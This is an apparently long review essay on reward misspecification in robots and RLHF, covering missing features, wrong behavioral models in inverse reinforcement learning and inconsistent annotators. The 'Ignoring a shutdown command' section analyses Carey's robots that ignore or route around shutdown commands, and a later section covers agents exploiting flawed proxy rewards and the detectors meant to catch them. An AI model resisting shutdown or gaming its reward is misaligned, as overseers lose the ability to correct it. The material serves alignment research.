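The test relies on the maximum likelihood estimate. The estimate from a single order grows without limit unless the designer caps the size of the weights. With a generous cap, it agrees with the order whenever any weights can explain it. A Bayesian robot might reject an explainable order because its prior outweighs the evidence, so its disagreement wouldn't show that a feature was missing. The maximum likelihood robot also acts the same way if it assumes the wrong β, one kind of error about how people choose.

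However, the test misses a lot because it only detects orders that no weights could explain, and these become rare as the number of features approaches the number of actions. With ten random actions, nine features are enough to make any of the actions optimal under some weights. So in the setting of these simulations, a robot that lacks one of the ten features passes the test with full agreement. With only two options, some weights can explain either choice unless the options have identical features, so the test would almost never detect anything in the pairwise comparisons that RLHF uses. Milli and colleagues recommend erring on the side of too many features. That seems right for learning the weights, but extra features also leave fewer orders that the test can detect.

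### Ignoring a shutdown command

Refusing an order matters most if the order is to shut down. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had shown that a robot uncertain about a person's goals has an incentive to accept shutdown, because the command is evidence that continuing would be bad. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that this incentive can vanish if the robot's reward class is wrong. In CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a robot tries to maximize a person's reward without knowing what that reward is.

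In Carey's basic game, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ. Only the person knows θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action yields either 2 or −50. There is also a 10% chance that a programming error has flipped a sign, in which case the robot values the risky action at 2 + 52θ. This is at least 2 for either value of θ, so the faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person orders. Even if the person gives perfect orders, the game is worth −1.05 on average, because 5% of the time the faulty robot takes the risky action when it yields −50.

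Adding a shutdown command after the risky action changes nothing, because the faulty robot still expects to gain by continuing. Carey tries several patches:

- Programmers can hard-code the robot to shut down on command. The person then orders the safe action first and shutdown if the robot takes the risky one, which is worth 0.9 on average. But if the faulty robot can take a path on which the command doesn't work, it will.
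- They can give the robot a large reward for shutting down. A correctly working robot will then shut down too, and accomplish nothing.
- They can compensate the robot for whatever it would lose by shutting down. This works if avoiding the command costs the robot something, however little, and fails if avoiding it brings even a tiny gain.

Carey also gives a counterexample to the test of Milli and colleagues. Suppose the person always orders a good action, but the robot's model treats that action and a bad one as the same action. Whenever the robot chooses this combined action, it performs the bad one. During the trial period, its predictions look perfect. It then starts acting on its own estimate and performs the bad action every time. If the good action was shutting down, the robot permanently ignores shutdown commands. This is an extreme case of a missing feature, since the model leaves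 out whatever distinguishes the two actions.

### How realistic the counterexamples are

Neither side expects designers to get the reward class exactly right. Milli and colleagues call it "almost certain" that a robot's models of human preferences and behavior will be incorrect. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), which Hadfield-Menell co-wrote, argues that perfect reward specification is routinely impossible, much as contracts between people cannot cover every contingency.

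Milli and colleagues want robots that eventually decide for themselves when to obey, and that err toward obedience until then. Carey disagrees about what to rely on in the meantime. He points out that a shutdown command exists for the occasions when everything else has failed, so it shouldn't depend on a correct prior, reward class and list of actions. Reasoning over every value that could matter is intractable, so designers will use approximations, any of which may contain a bug. He would prefer a small module, simple enough to verify, that can override the rest of the system and that the robot has no incentive to disable or avoid. He thinks such a system is feasible but does not construct one.

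The sign-error games are weaker evidence than they appear because they depend on θ having only two possible values. If θ could be any number, as the weights can in the simulations of Milli and colleagues, then θ = −1 would cancel the sign error, and enough orders would teach the robot to avoid the risky action. Carey also chose the 10% error rate and the loss of 50 for illustration, so the games show that such failures are possible but not how common they are. The combined-actions example is stronger evidence because no weights can separate two actions that look identical to the robot, however many orders it receives.

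### Optimizing a reward that omits attributes

The coffee robot loses a fixed amount on each trip, but *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) identifies conditions under which the loss from an omission has no limit. In the paper's model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Limited resources force trade-offs among them. The robot's reward, called a proxy, covers only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps increasing it as far as possible.

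Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1, diversity and well-being start at 7, none can fall below zero, and the proxy contains only revenue and engagement. If the system raises those two equally and lowers the other two equally, utility rises from 16 to a peak of 20, when all four are at 5. It then falls to 14.1 as diversity and well-being reach zero. A developer who watched only the early stages would think the proxy was working well.

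For the loss to be unlimited, two conditions must hold:

- For any level of utility, the feasible states that reach at least that level form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under the first condition, for any level of utility, however low, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually brings utility to that level or below if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Without the first condition, this result does not hold for some proxies and some ways of optimizing them. The condition holds, for example, when the attributes' benefits and the resources they use simply add up, each extra unit of an attribute requires at least some minimum amount of resources, and the benefit per unit of resources shrinks toward zero as an attribute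 grows.

An example with two attributes, a and b, shows why diminishing returns matter. Suppose their sum can be at most zero and utility is −exp(−a) − exp(−b). At a = b = 0, utility is −2. A robot rewarded only for a will raise it by lowering b. Utility falls to about −20 at a = 3, b = −3, and to about −22,000 at a = 10, b = −10. If utility were a + b, the same robot would do no harm, because each unit gained in a would make up for the unit lost from b.

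Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. In the first, the robot holds every omitted attribute at its starting value. A suitable proxy then matches true utility, so any gain in the proxy is a gain in true utility. But it is hard to hold constant a large set of attributes that nobody has listed. In the second, the person keeps changing the proxy. This guarantees improvement if the robot wastes nothing, the proxy always contains the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resources, and the person updates it before the robot has moved far. If the robot can be wasteful, switching it off immediately gives the best worst-case guarantee. To update the proxy, the person must also know all the attributes and how much each one currently matters. Updating therefore helps when the reward can include only a few attributes at a time, but not when nobody has thought of the missing one.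 It also requires the robot to accept the updates, and Carey's faulty robots don't accept them.

### Omitted features in trained agents

Simulations from 2022 show similar losses in trained agents. In the nine flawed rewards that Pan and colleagues built, the kind of flaw made a difference:

| Flaw in the proxy | Proxies | True reward fell | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting: right considerations, wrong weights | 4 | 1 | 1 |
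| Ontology: a different measure for the same concept | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Scope: measurement over too narrow a domain | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Wrong weights were less harmful than wrong measures, which fits the theory, but nine handmade cases are too few to establish a pattern.

The clearest example of an omitted feature is the epidemic reward that leaves out political cost, although Pan and colleagues class it under ontology. The agent chose how strict social distancing should be. Larger networks learned to impose restrictions before infections were visible, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. This policy scored very well on the reward's measures, but it imposed strict rules on a public that could see no reason for them, which might well provoke unrest.

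In most of the environments, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated even for agents that exploited the difference, so checking the correlation before deployment would have given little warning. Pan and colleagues also tested three detectors that tried to catch bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy. They scored each detector by how often it rated a problematic policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, where guessing gives 50%. On the epidemic task, one detector scored 45% and another 88%, and each of the three scored below 60% on at least one task.

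### Low confidence as a sign of misfit

A robot can also look for misfit in the human input, as the test of Milli and colleagues does, but without requiring an order that is impossible to explain. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that estimates β along with the weights. If a person looks erratic under every available set of weights, the robot treats this as a sign that its features are inadequate. In the coffee example, with weights scaled to a length of 1, the estimated β would be about 5.1 for the robot with both features and 0.39 for the one with only speed.

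Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm holding a cup of coffee. When people kept the cup away from a laptop, a feature the robot's model included, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right weights. When they kept the cup away from their own bodies, a feature the model lacked, the robot had low confidence in all weights. But from a different starting position, some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot drew the wrong conclusion with high confidence. The model also included closeness to the table, but people found it hard to demonstrate this in the way the robot measured it, so a single demonstration could wrongly suggest that a feature was missing.

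They also warn that richer model classes make misfit harder to detect, because each input will fit at least one candidate fairly well. The robot then needs many varied inputs to tell that no single candidate explains them all. This is a serious limitation for large reward models, which can fit almost any small set of judgments.

A robot that detects misfit has to respond to it. Milli and colleagues' robot defers to the person indefinitely. Bobu and colleagues' robot barely changes its reward after a physical correction that it can't explain, which prevents it from learning something false but doesn't teach it what the person wanted. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), the robot asks for a new feature whenever its estimate of β falls below a threshold. The person teaches the feature by guiding the robot from states where the feature is strongly present to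 states where it is absent, a method from *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020). For the laptop, the person would start with the cup right above it and move the cup away.

### Asking about features and adding them

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses a milder problem, in which the robot has the right feature but people neglected it while teaching. Features people attend to vary little from one demonstration to the next, while neglected ones vary widely. The robot finds the features whose variation suggests neglect, names them, and asks for new demonstrations with those features in mind.

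In a study with 12 participants, when the robot named the feature it was neglecting, people gave demonstrations that raised its score by 0.021 on average, on a scale where 1 is the full range of possible rewards. Asking for demonstrations without any guidance lowered the score by 0.018, and showing people the robot's own attempt first lowered it by 0.016. These effects are small. The robot also always named the right feature, so the study did not test how well a robot can find that feature itself.

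A follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), replaces the extra demonstrations with choices between pairs of movements that differ mainly in the neglected feature. In simulation, this approach beat a standard method of choosing questions by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. Both methods assume that the feature is already on a list of candidates, so they can resolve an ambiguity but cannot repair a model class that lacks the feature.

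*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, a system that uses a language model to extend the list of features. FLEX starts from a typed complaint, such as a request not to spill coffee on a laptop, and the language model judges whether the current features cover it. If they don't, the model proposes a new feature and writes the code that computes it. It can then broaden the feature, for example from laptops to all electronics, and remove features that no longer seem relevant. The robot still learns the weights from demonstrations.

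Across seven navigation scenarios, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1 is optimal. A method that could only add features scored 1.00 when the robot needed only an addition, but between 0.59 and 0.95 otherwise. Because FLEX uses the meaning of what people type, it can find a missing feature from one complaint, even if the old features could have explained the person's behavior statistically. The experiments used GPT-4o, which is now an old model, so a current one might well do better.

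FLEX works best for preferences that most people share, such as keeping liquids away from electronics. Its developers acknowledge that it breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences. Those are probably also the ones a designer is most likely to leave out. FLEX also needs someone to notice the problem and report it. In the user study, participants saw the robot's path next to the ideal one before typing a correction, but people outside a laboratory rarely have that comparison.

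## Inferring goals with the wrong theory of human choice

A learner can have every relevant feature and still infer the wrong goal if its model of how people choose is wrong. Inverse reinforcement learning can't observe rewards directly, so it infers them from behavior using a behavioral model, which maps each possible reward to the behavior it would produce. If that model is wrong, the learner may attribute a mistake, a habit or impatience to the person's goals.

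Suppose someone chooses each evening between television, which is worth 1 immediately, and piano practice, which brings satisfaction worth 5 ten days later. She discounts each day of delay by a factor of 0.8, so practice feels worth 5 × 0.8¹⁰, or 0.54. If she picks each option with probability proportional to exp(value), she practices on 39% of evenings. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.95 would infer from the same 39% that the satisfaction is worth only 0.9. It would then recommend television even if the satisfaction came the same night. Observing more evenings would only make the learner more confident in 0.9. Its model reproduces her behavior exactly, so a robot that checks for poor fit, like those in the previous section, would not detect the error.

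### Three standard links from reward to behavior

Most inverse reinforcement learning uses one of three behavioral models:

- Optimality: the person always takes an action that maximizes expected discounted reward.
- Boltzmann rationality: the person takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(β × Q(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the expected discounted reward of taking a and acting optimally from then on.
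- Maximum causal entropy: the person maximizes expected discounted reward plus α times the entropy, or randomness, of her own choices at each step.

For a single choice, the Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy models give the same probabilities if α = 1/β. Over several steps they can differ greatly, because a maximum-entropy agent values having many options later. Suppose one door leads to a single prize worth 1 and another leads to a choice of ten prizes worth 0.9 each. With β = α = 1 and no discounting, a Boltzmann-rational person picks the first door 52% of the time, while a maximum-entropy agent picks the second 90% of the time. A learner that watched the maximum-entropy agent but assumed Boltzmann rationality would conclude that the ten prizes were worth 3.2 each.

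### Behavior alone does not separate goals from irrationality

A designer who doesn't trust any of these models might try to learn the model and the reward together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this can't work without further assumptions. They call the behavioral model a planner, p, and say that a planner and a reward R fit an observed policy π if p(R) = π. Every reward fits when paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs π. This is true even if the learner knows the policy perfectly, so further observation doesn't help.

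The usual answer to this kind of ambiguity is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. They then point to three absurd explanations that fit any policy:

- The planner always outputs π, and the reward is zero everywhere.
- The planner maximizes immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.
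- The planner minimizes immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.

All three are close to the simplest explanations available. Any planner and reward that fit must contain the information in π, because applying the planner to the reward produces π. So a program that describes them can't be much shorter than the shortest program for π. But adding a few lines of code to that program is enough to produce any of the absurd explanations, so a preference for simplicity doesn't rule them out.

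A similar argument applies even to a sensible explanation of someone's behavior. Reversing the sign of the reward, and having the planner treat every reward as if its sign were reversed, leaves the behavior the same and adds a line or two to the program. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish a person who wants something and pursues it fairly well from one who wants the opposite and fails systematically.

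Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. They argue mainly that a full account of human irrationality needs a lot of detail. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Cultures also differ in what they count as rational. The conjecture seems plausible, but the sign reversal does not depend on it. Both proofs do require a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could give the correct explanation the shortest code.

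They conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior. People infer each other's goals all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions of this kind. Asking people what they want does not avoid the result, because an answer is also behavior, and for any reward, some planner will explain it. A designer therefore has to choose between a narrow set of behavioral models, which probably leaves out the true one, and a set wide enough to include it, which leaves the goal undetermined.

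### How much error each model tolerates

If a designer has to assume some model, it would help to know which errors it can withstand. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact answer for the three standard models. Let f be the model that the learner assumes and g the one that describes the person. With unlimited data, a learner watching a person with true reward R* will settle on some reward R̂ for which f(R̂) = g(R*). They call f robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

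1. Whenever f(R̂) = g(R*), the rewards R̂ and R* are equivalent.
2. Whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), the rewards R₁ and R₂ are equivalent, so the learner would also succeed if its model were right.
3. Any behavior that g can produce, f can produce too, so the learner never sees something it considers impossible.
4. f and g differ.

"Equivalent" can have a weak meaning, that both rewards make the same policies optimal, or a strict one, that they put all policies in the same order. The choice makes a large difference:

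| Assumed model | Errors tolerated if only the best policies matter | Errors tolerated if the whole ordering matters |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None, and it fails even when correct |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, as long as every action has some chance and the best actions are the likeliest | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but they are hard to describe | Only a wrong α |

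The optimality model does badly because it treats every choice as optimal. If the person ever chooses a worse action, the learned reward makes that action optimal. The Boltzmann model assumes much less about the person. For example, she might pick A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. She actually prefers C to B, but picks B more often because an advertisement keeps it in her mind. A Boltzmann learner correctly infers that A is best but wrongly infers that B is better than C. This error matters only when A is unavailable.

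The strict meaning is probably more relevant to AI training, which rarely reaches the optimal policy. By that standard, the Boltzmann model's tolerance narrows from a wide range of errors to errors in a single parameter.

A wrong β doesn't change how the learned reward ranks policies, because it only rescales the reward. If the person has β = 2 and the learner assumes β = 1, the learner reproduces her choices by doubling every reward. But the error matters for training with a KL penalty, because doubling the reward has the same effect as halving the penalty strength λ. A learner that underestimates β will therefore optimize the reward more strongly than its designer intended. This result also assumes that the person's β is the same in every situation. Someone who takes care over some decisions and rushes others is Boltzmann-rational in each, but no single β describes her.

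### A slightly wrong discount rate

None of the three models is robust to an error in the discount factor or in the environment's dynamics, the probabilities with which actions lead to new states. In 2024, Skalse and Abate proved that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee even a nearly correct ordering of policies, contrary to what they had presumed in 2023.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replace equivalence with a distance between rewards. Two rewards are at distance 0 if they order all policies identically, 1 if they order them oppositely, and about 0.5 if they are nearly unrelated. A small distance guarantees that optimizing one reward loses little under the other. They call a model ε-robust if the learned reward is always within ε of the true one. With a wrong β, the learned reward is still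 at distance 0 from the true one. But they prove that with any error in the discount factor, however small, the standard models are not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5, unless actions have no effect on what happens next. The same holds for any error in the dynamics.

Their explanation uses an environment with three states, and numbers make it concrete. A person can walk straight home, which is worth 0, or go through a shop, which brings one reward on entering and another a step later on leaving. Her discount factor is 0.90, entering is worth 0.9 to her and leaving is worth nothing. With β = 1, she goes through the shop 71% of the time. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.89 can infer from this only that

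reward on entering + 0.89 × reward on leaving = 0.9.

The true rewards satisfy this equation, but so do 89.9 for entering and −100 for leaving. At her actual discount factor of 0.90, those two rewards add up to 89.9 − 90 = −0.1, so the learned reward favors walking straight home. If the learner's discount factor were 0.899, rewards about ten times as large would have the same effect. An arbitrarily small error in the discount factor can have this effect if the rewards can be large enough and nearly cancel.

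Skalse and Abate's example for the dynamics is a slippery floor. A robot that tries to move right goes right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other directions work similarly. One reward gives +1 for any rightward movement and −1 for any leftward movement. Another gives +2 for each rightward diagonal but −1 for moving straight right, with the signs reversed on the left. On the slippery floor, both rewards average +1 for trying to go right, so they produce the same behavior. On a dry floor, where the robot always moves straight, the first reward favors going right and the second favors going left. A learner that watches someone on the slippery floor can't tell the two rewards apart, even if its theory of human choice is perfect, so it might act on the wrong one when the floor is dry.

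A third theorem concerns small errors of any kind in the observed behavior. People with weak preferences act almost at random. With β = 1, a person who values A over B by 0.01 picks A 50.25% of the time, and a person with the opposite preference picks A 49.75% of the time, so an error of half a percentage point reverses the conclusion. Skalse and Abate prove that every model in which behavior changes continuously with the reward has this weakness, including the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models. Excluding small rewards doesn't remove the weakness, because large rewards can nearly cancel and leave a weak preference.

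These are worst-case results over all possible rewards, which limits their practical relevance. Few people are likely to value entering a shop at 90 and leaving it at −100. A narrower class of rewards could exclude such pairs. For example, if only one transition in the environment carries a reward, a wrong discount factor no longer changes which policies are optimal. But the narrower class must still contain the true reward, which brings back the problem of missing features. Discount factors are also hard to get right, since studies' estimates of how people discount the future vary widely.

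### When a better model gives a better reward

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, had reached a more hopeful conclusion. They parameterize the reward by θ and measure the error in the human model by the KL divergence between what the person does and what the model predicts. They prove one negative and one positive result.

The negative result holds for any environment with continuous actions, any assumed model and any finite dataset. For any error bound, however small, some human policy stays within that bound of the assumed model at every state and for every reward, yet leads the learner to infer a very wrong θ. The recorded actions are also the most likely ones under this policy. The construction starts with a person who follows the assumed model and adds an extra preference for tiny intervals around the actions in the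 dataset. The intervals are so narrow that the person's overall behavior hardly changes, but every data point falls inside one.

The positive result requires strong log-concavity. Roughly, the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downward everywhere as θ changes, by at least some amount c > 0. Then

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence,

where the divergence is an average over the states that the person visits. With unlimited data the proof is short:

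1. The learner picks the θ̂ that gives the person's actions the highest average log-probability under its model.
2. Because of the curvature, the true θ* falls short of that highest value by at least c/2 times the squared distance between θ̂ and θ*.
3. No model can predict the person's actions better than her own policy does, and the assumed model at θ* falls short of that limit by exactly the KL divergence. So θ* can't fall short of θ̂ by more than that.

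This is graceful degradation in form, with an approximation factor of 2/c, but the factor can be large. For comparisons between two options with β = 1, it is about 10 if utilities can differ by at most 1, and about 300 if they can differ by up to 5. If the true difference is 5 and the person answers at random 5% of the time, the KL divergence is only 0.024, yet a learner that doesn't account for the random answers infers a difference of 3.4.

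Log-concavity can also fail in ordinary situations. In a small navigation task from Hong and colleagues, going up is best only if θ is below 4 or above 6. As θ rises, going up becomes less attractive and then more attractive again, so the same behavior can fit two distant values of θ.

Their experiments favor the positive result. In three small gridworlds, the learner inferred the value of a goal beyond dangerous lava from the behavior of simulated people, who could also stop at a nearer, less valuable spot. These people either underestimated how often they would slip or discounted the future too heavily. In a lunar landing game, the learner inferred the location of the landing pad from simulated pilots who misjudged their engines or were still learning to fly. In each case, the reward error grew with the model error, without sudden jumps.

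Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing the landing game and trained a network to imitate them. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before reaching the pad. The researchers then gave the learner a series of human models, ranging from near-optimal play to the network that imitated the real players. The error in the inferred location fell as the model became more like the real players.

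A small error in the discount factor can be nearly harmless in Hong and colleagues' analysis but ruinous in Skalse and Abate's because Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward fits the data best. In the shop example, infinitely many pairs of rewards fit equally well, so the curvature c is zero in the direction along which those pairs vary, and 2/c is infinite. Skalse and Abate object that the assumption fails in most real cases, and that distance between parameters is a poor measure of how much two rewards differ. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 moves its parameters a long way without changing any decision, while two tiny rewards can be close together and rank all policies in opposite orders.

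The positive result is a better guide than the negative one when the learner estimates a few quantities from varied behavior. The adversarial person in the negative result is too contrived to worry about, since nobody's biases follow the contents of a dataset. But each experiment estimated a single number, so the experiments are weak evidence about reward models with millions of parameters, where many different rewards may fit. A penalty on large rewards would restore some curvature and rule out pairs such as 89.9 and −100, but it would also be a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, and it might exclude the true rewards.

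### Options the person never considered

All three standard models compare what a person did with what she could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies what happens when the learner is wrong about which options she had. In its example, a shop sells an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging and a cheaper, larger one in dull packaging. The shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes she compared both concludes that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

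A Boltzmann model calculates an option's probability by dividing its exp(β × value) by the sum of exp(β × value) over all the options. The shopper had only one option, so her purchase was certain and carried no information about her tastes. The robot's sum wrongly includes a second pack, which makes it look as if she rejected that pack.

Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in four gridworlds with lava, running 24 trials for each type of error. They measured regret, the reward lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options. The median regret was zero for every type, so the error often made no difference to what the robot did, but the average regret differed much more between types.

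In the harmless case, the person's real options and the robot's assumed ones both include the best option, and one set contains the other. Average regret was 0.04 when the robot assumed too few options and −0.04 when it assumed too many. If the person would make the same choice from either set, swapping the sets changes only the sign of the regret, so expected regret is zero when both arrangements are equally likely. But a designer makes only one of these errors, so a zero average does not mean that a particular robot will have zero regret.

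In the severe case, the robot's set of options includes better ones that the person never had and leaves out others that she did have. Her choice can then be the worst option in the set. In one trial, a person with only two poor routes took the one that crossed slightly less lava. Every other route in the robot's set was shorter and crossed less lava, so the robot inferred that she liked both lava and long routes, when she actually disliked both. Across the severe-case trials, regret averaged 2.06 and reached 24.7 in the worst trial.

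If the robot imagined the same kind of better options but also included all her real ones, average regret was only 0.23. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest that designers assume too many options rather than too few. This is not always safe. In the peanut example, the robot's mistake was to include a pack that the shopper never saw. The choice sets were also random, so they give little evidence about which errors people's habits of attention would cause. When Freedman and colleagues simulated a more realistic bias, in which the person considered only routes that end at the goal, regret was 0.67.

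### People who are trying to teach

Someone who knows that a robot is watching may act differently in order to teach it. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) compare a literal person, who just pursues her goal, with a pedagogic person, who chooses actions that make her goal clear. A robot can assume the wrong kind, and Milli and Dragan ask whether it is worse to treat a pedagogic person as literal or a literal person as pedagogic.

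Suppose a robot is trying to learn whether it may walk on the grass, and initially considers both answers equally likely. If grass is allowed, a literal person takes the grass or the pavement with equal probability, but a teacher always takes the grass to show that it is fine. When the robot sees someone on the pavement, it puts the probability that grass is forbidden at two thirds if it assumes she is literal, and at one if it assumes she is teaching. If she is in fact teaching, a robot that assumes she is literal favors the right answer with too little confidence. But if she is a literal person who took the pavement even though grass is allowed, a robot that assumes she is teaching wrongly becomes certain that grass is forbidden.

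Milli and Dragan prove that the second mistake is never the less costly one, in any task where person and robot share the same payoff. Write H₀ and H₁ for the literal and the teaching person, R₀ and R₁ for the robots that respond best to each, and U for the payoff. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The first inequality holds because R₁ is the best response to a teacher. The second holds because teaching, by definition, is at least as good for the literal robot as ordinary behavior. The third holds because R₀ is the best response to a literal person. So a literal robot with a teacher does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal person.

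They then used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved through small grids. Each of three tile colors could be safe or dangerous, giving eight possible rewards. Some participants only collected points, while others knew that a learner would watch them. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot with literal people did worse than the literal robot with teachers. More surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot with people who were trying to teach, though that difference was not statistically significant.

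Part of the reason is that not everyone who is told to teach does so the way the model expects. The pedagogic model fit better than the literal model for only 70% of them. In simulations with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot was still more accurate in those simulations, so real teachers must also depart from the model in ways that Milli and Dragan did not identify.

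Giving the pedagogic robot a model that predicted people better did not help. Milli and Dragan prove that one model can be better than another at predicting behavior but worse at inferring its cause. Their example has two possible goals and three possible actions. The first action occurs only under the first goal and the third only under the second, so only the second action is ambiguous. One model makes the whole dataset four times as probable as the other does, because it predicts more accurately how often the third action occurs, but this doesn't help tell the goals apart. That model is worse on the ambiguous action, and it gives the true goals a joint probability of 12.5%, while the other gives them 14.8%.

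This qualifies the hopeful result of Hong and colleagues. They write that a more accurate human model will steadily improve the learned reward, but their theorem shows only that the upper limit on the error falls. The error itself can rise even as the human model becomes more accurate. A designer choosing between human models should therefore test how well each one recovers known goals, as well as how well it predicts behavior.

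### Irrational behavior as evidence

Departures from rationality can sometimes help a learner infer goals. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with various biases and gave the learner the correct model of each bias. In all three of their environments, some types and amounts of irrationality led to better inference than perfect rationality did. They also proved that some irrational behavior can be arbitrarily more informative than rational behavior.

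For example, suppose a person can have a snack worth 1 now or walk twelve steps to a prize worth either 10 or 20. A patient person walks to the prize in both cases, so her choice doesn't reveal which value it has. A person who discounts each step by a factor of 0.8 values the prize at 0.69 if it is worth 10 and at 1.37 if it is worth 20. She takes the snack in the first case and walks in the second, so a learner that uses the correct discount factor can tell the two apart. If she takes the snack, a learner that models her as patient will infer that the prize is worth less than 1.

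Chan and colleagues take this as encouraging, since it is probably easier to learn how people are irrational than to make them rational. But the benefit depends on having the right model of that irrationality. Skalse and Abate report that the same study found large errors in the inferred reward when the model was wrong, and smaller errors as it improved. They add that Shah and colleagues ran into significant practical difficulties in 2019 when they tried to learn people's biases from data, in a separate step from learning the reward.

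## Annotators whose answers are biased or unsettled

The people in the examples so far had definite goals, even when they pursued them badly. Annotators who compare chatbot answers may have no settled opinion of the answers, or may favor some for reasons unrelated to quality. A Bradley-Terry model can't represent either problem because it treats every choice as evidence of utility.

Annotators' errors do more damage when they tend to favor one kind of answer. Suppose half of all annotators have no opinion and choose at random between A and B, while 80% of the rest prefer A. A then wins 65% of comparisons. With β = 1, the learned difference in reward shrinks from 1.39 to 0.62, but A still ranks first. Now suppose half the annotators again have no opinion, but 70% of them pick a flattering answer over a correct one, while 60% of those with an opinion prefer the correct answer. The correct answer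 wins only 45% of comparisons, so the flattering one ranks first.

### Answers without opinions behind them

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Later experiments showed that people often form a preference only when asked, so describing the same outcome as a "90% survival rate" or a "10% mortality rate" leads to different choices. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that RLHF has the same problem. They place annotators' answers on a spectrum from non-attitudes, which carry no information about values, to genuine preferences.

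They looked for examples in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. Some people had scored the same response to the same prompt more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues took the 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points and sorted them by type:

| Type of answer | Information about values | Suggested handling | Share of the 44 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
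| Non-attitude | None, because the person has no opinion | Exclude it or give it less weight | 57% |
| Constructed preference | Some, but it depends on what the person had in mind at the time | Improve the question and interpret with caution | 32% |
| Measurement artifact | None, because the person misread or misunderstood the task | Fix the task or screen annotators | 9% |
| Genuine preference | The most, though the opinion may still be forming | Train on it | 2% |

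One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and at 54, perhaps because it can seem balanced or evasive. The shares describe only unstable answers rather than all annotations. Ghafouri and colleagues also sorted the cases partly by content, reasoning that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting. Their finding that unstable scores for greetings are always non-attitudes therefore follows largely from how they defined the term.

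These diagnostics all compare a person's answers to equivalent questions. A developer can repeat an item later, reword it, swap the order of two responses, or ask about several items that involve the same value. None of these checks can catch an annotator who consistently applies an unintended criterion. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both will pass, and their disagreement will look like a difference in values.

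To study the effect of wording, Ghafouri and colleagues used a dataset from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts made the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a person's two ratings for a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help with disabling a nuclear reactor's safeguards at 100 in one wording and at 0 in another. This evidence is limited because there were only three pairs and a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. The overall level of inconsistency is also uncertain. For PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues report inconsistency in 20% of similar pairs in their main analysis and 55% in a robustness check on a much larger pool.

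### Whether filtering removes noise or people

The same paper reports that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts and moves mean ratings by over 13 points, but the details support smaller numbers. The mean ratings of the more consistent and less consistent halves of the annotators differ by 13.2 points, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only about 6.6 points.

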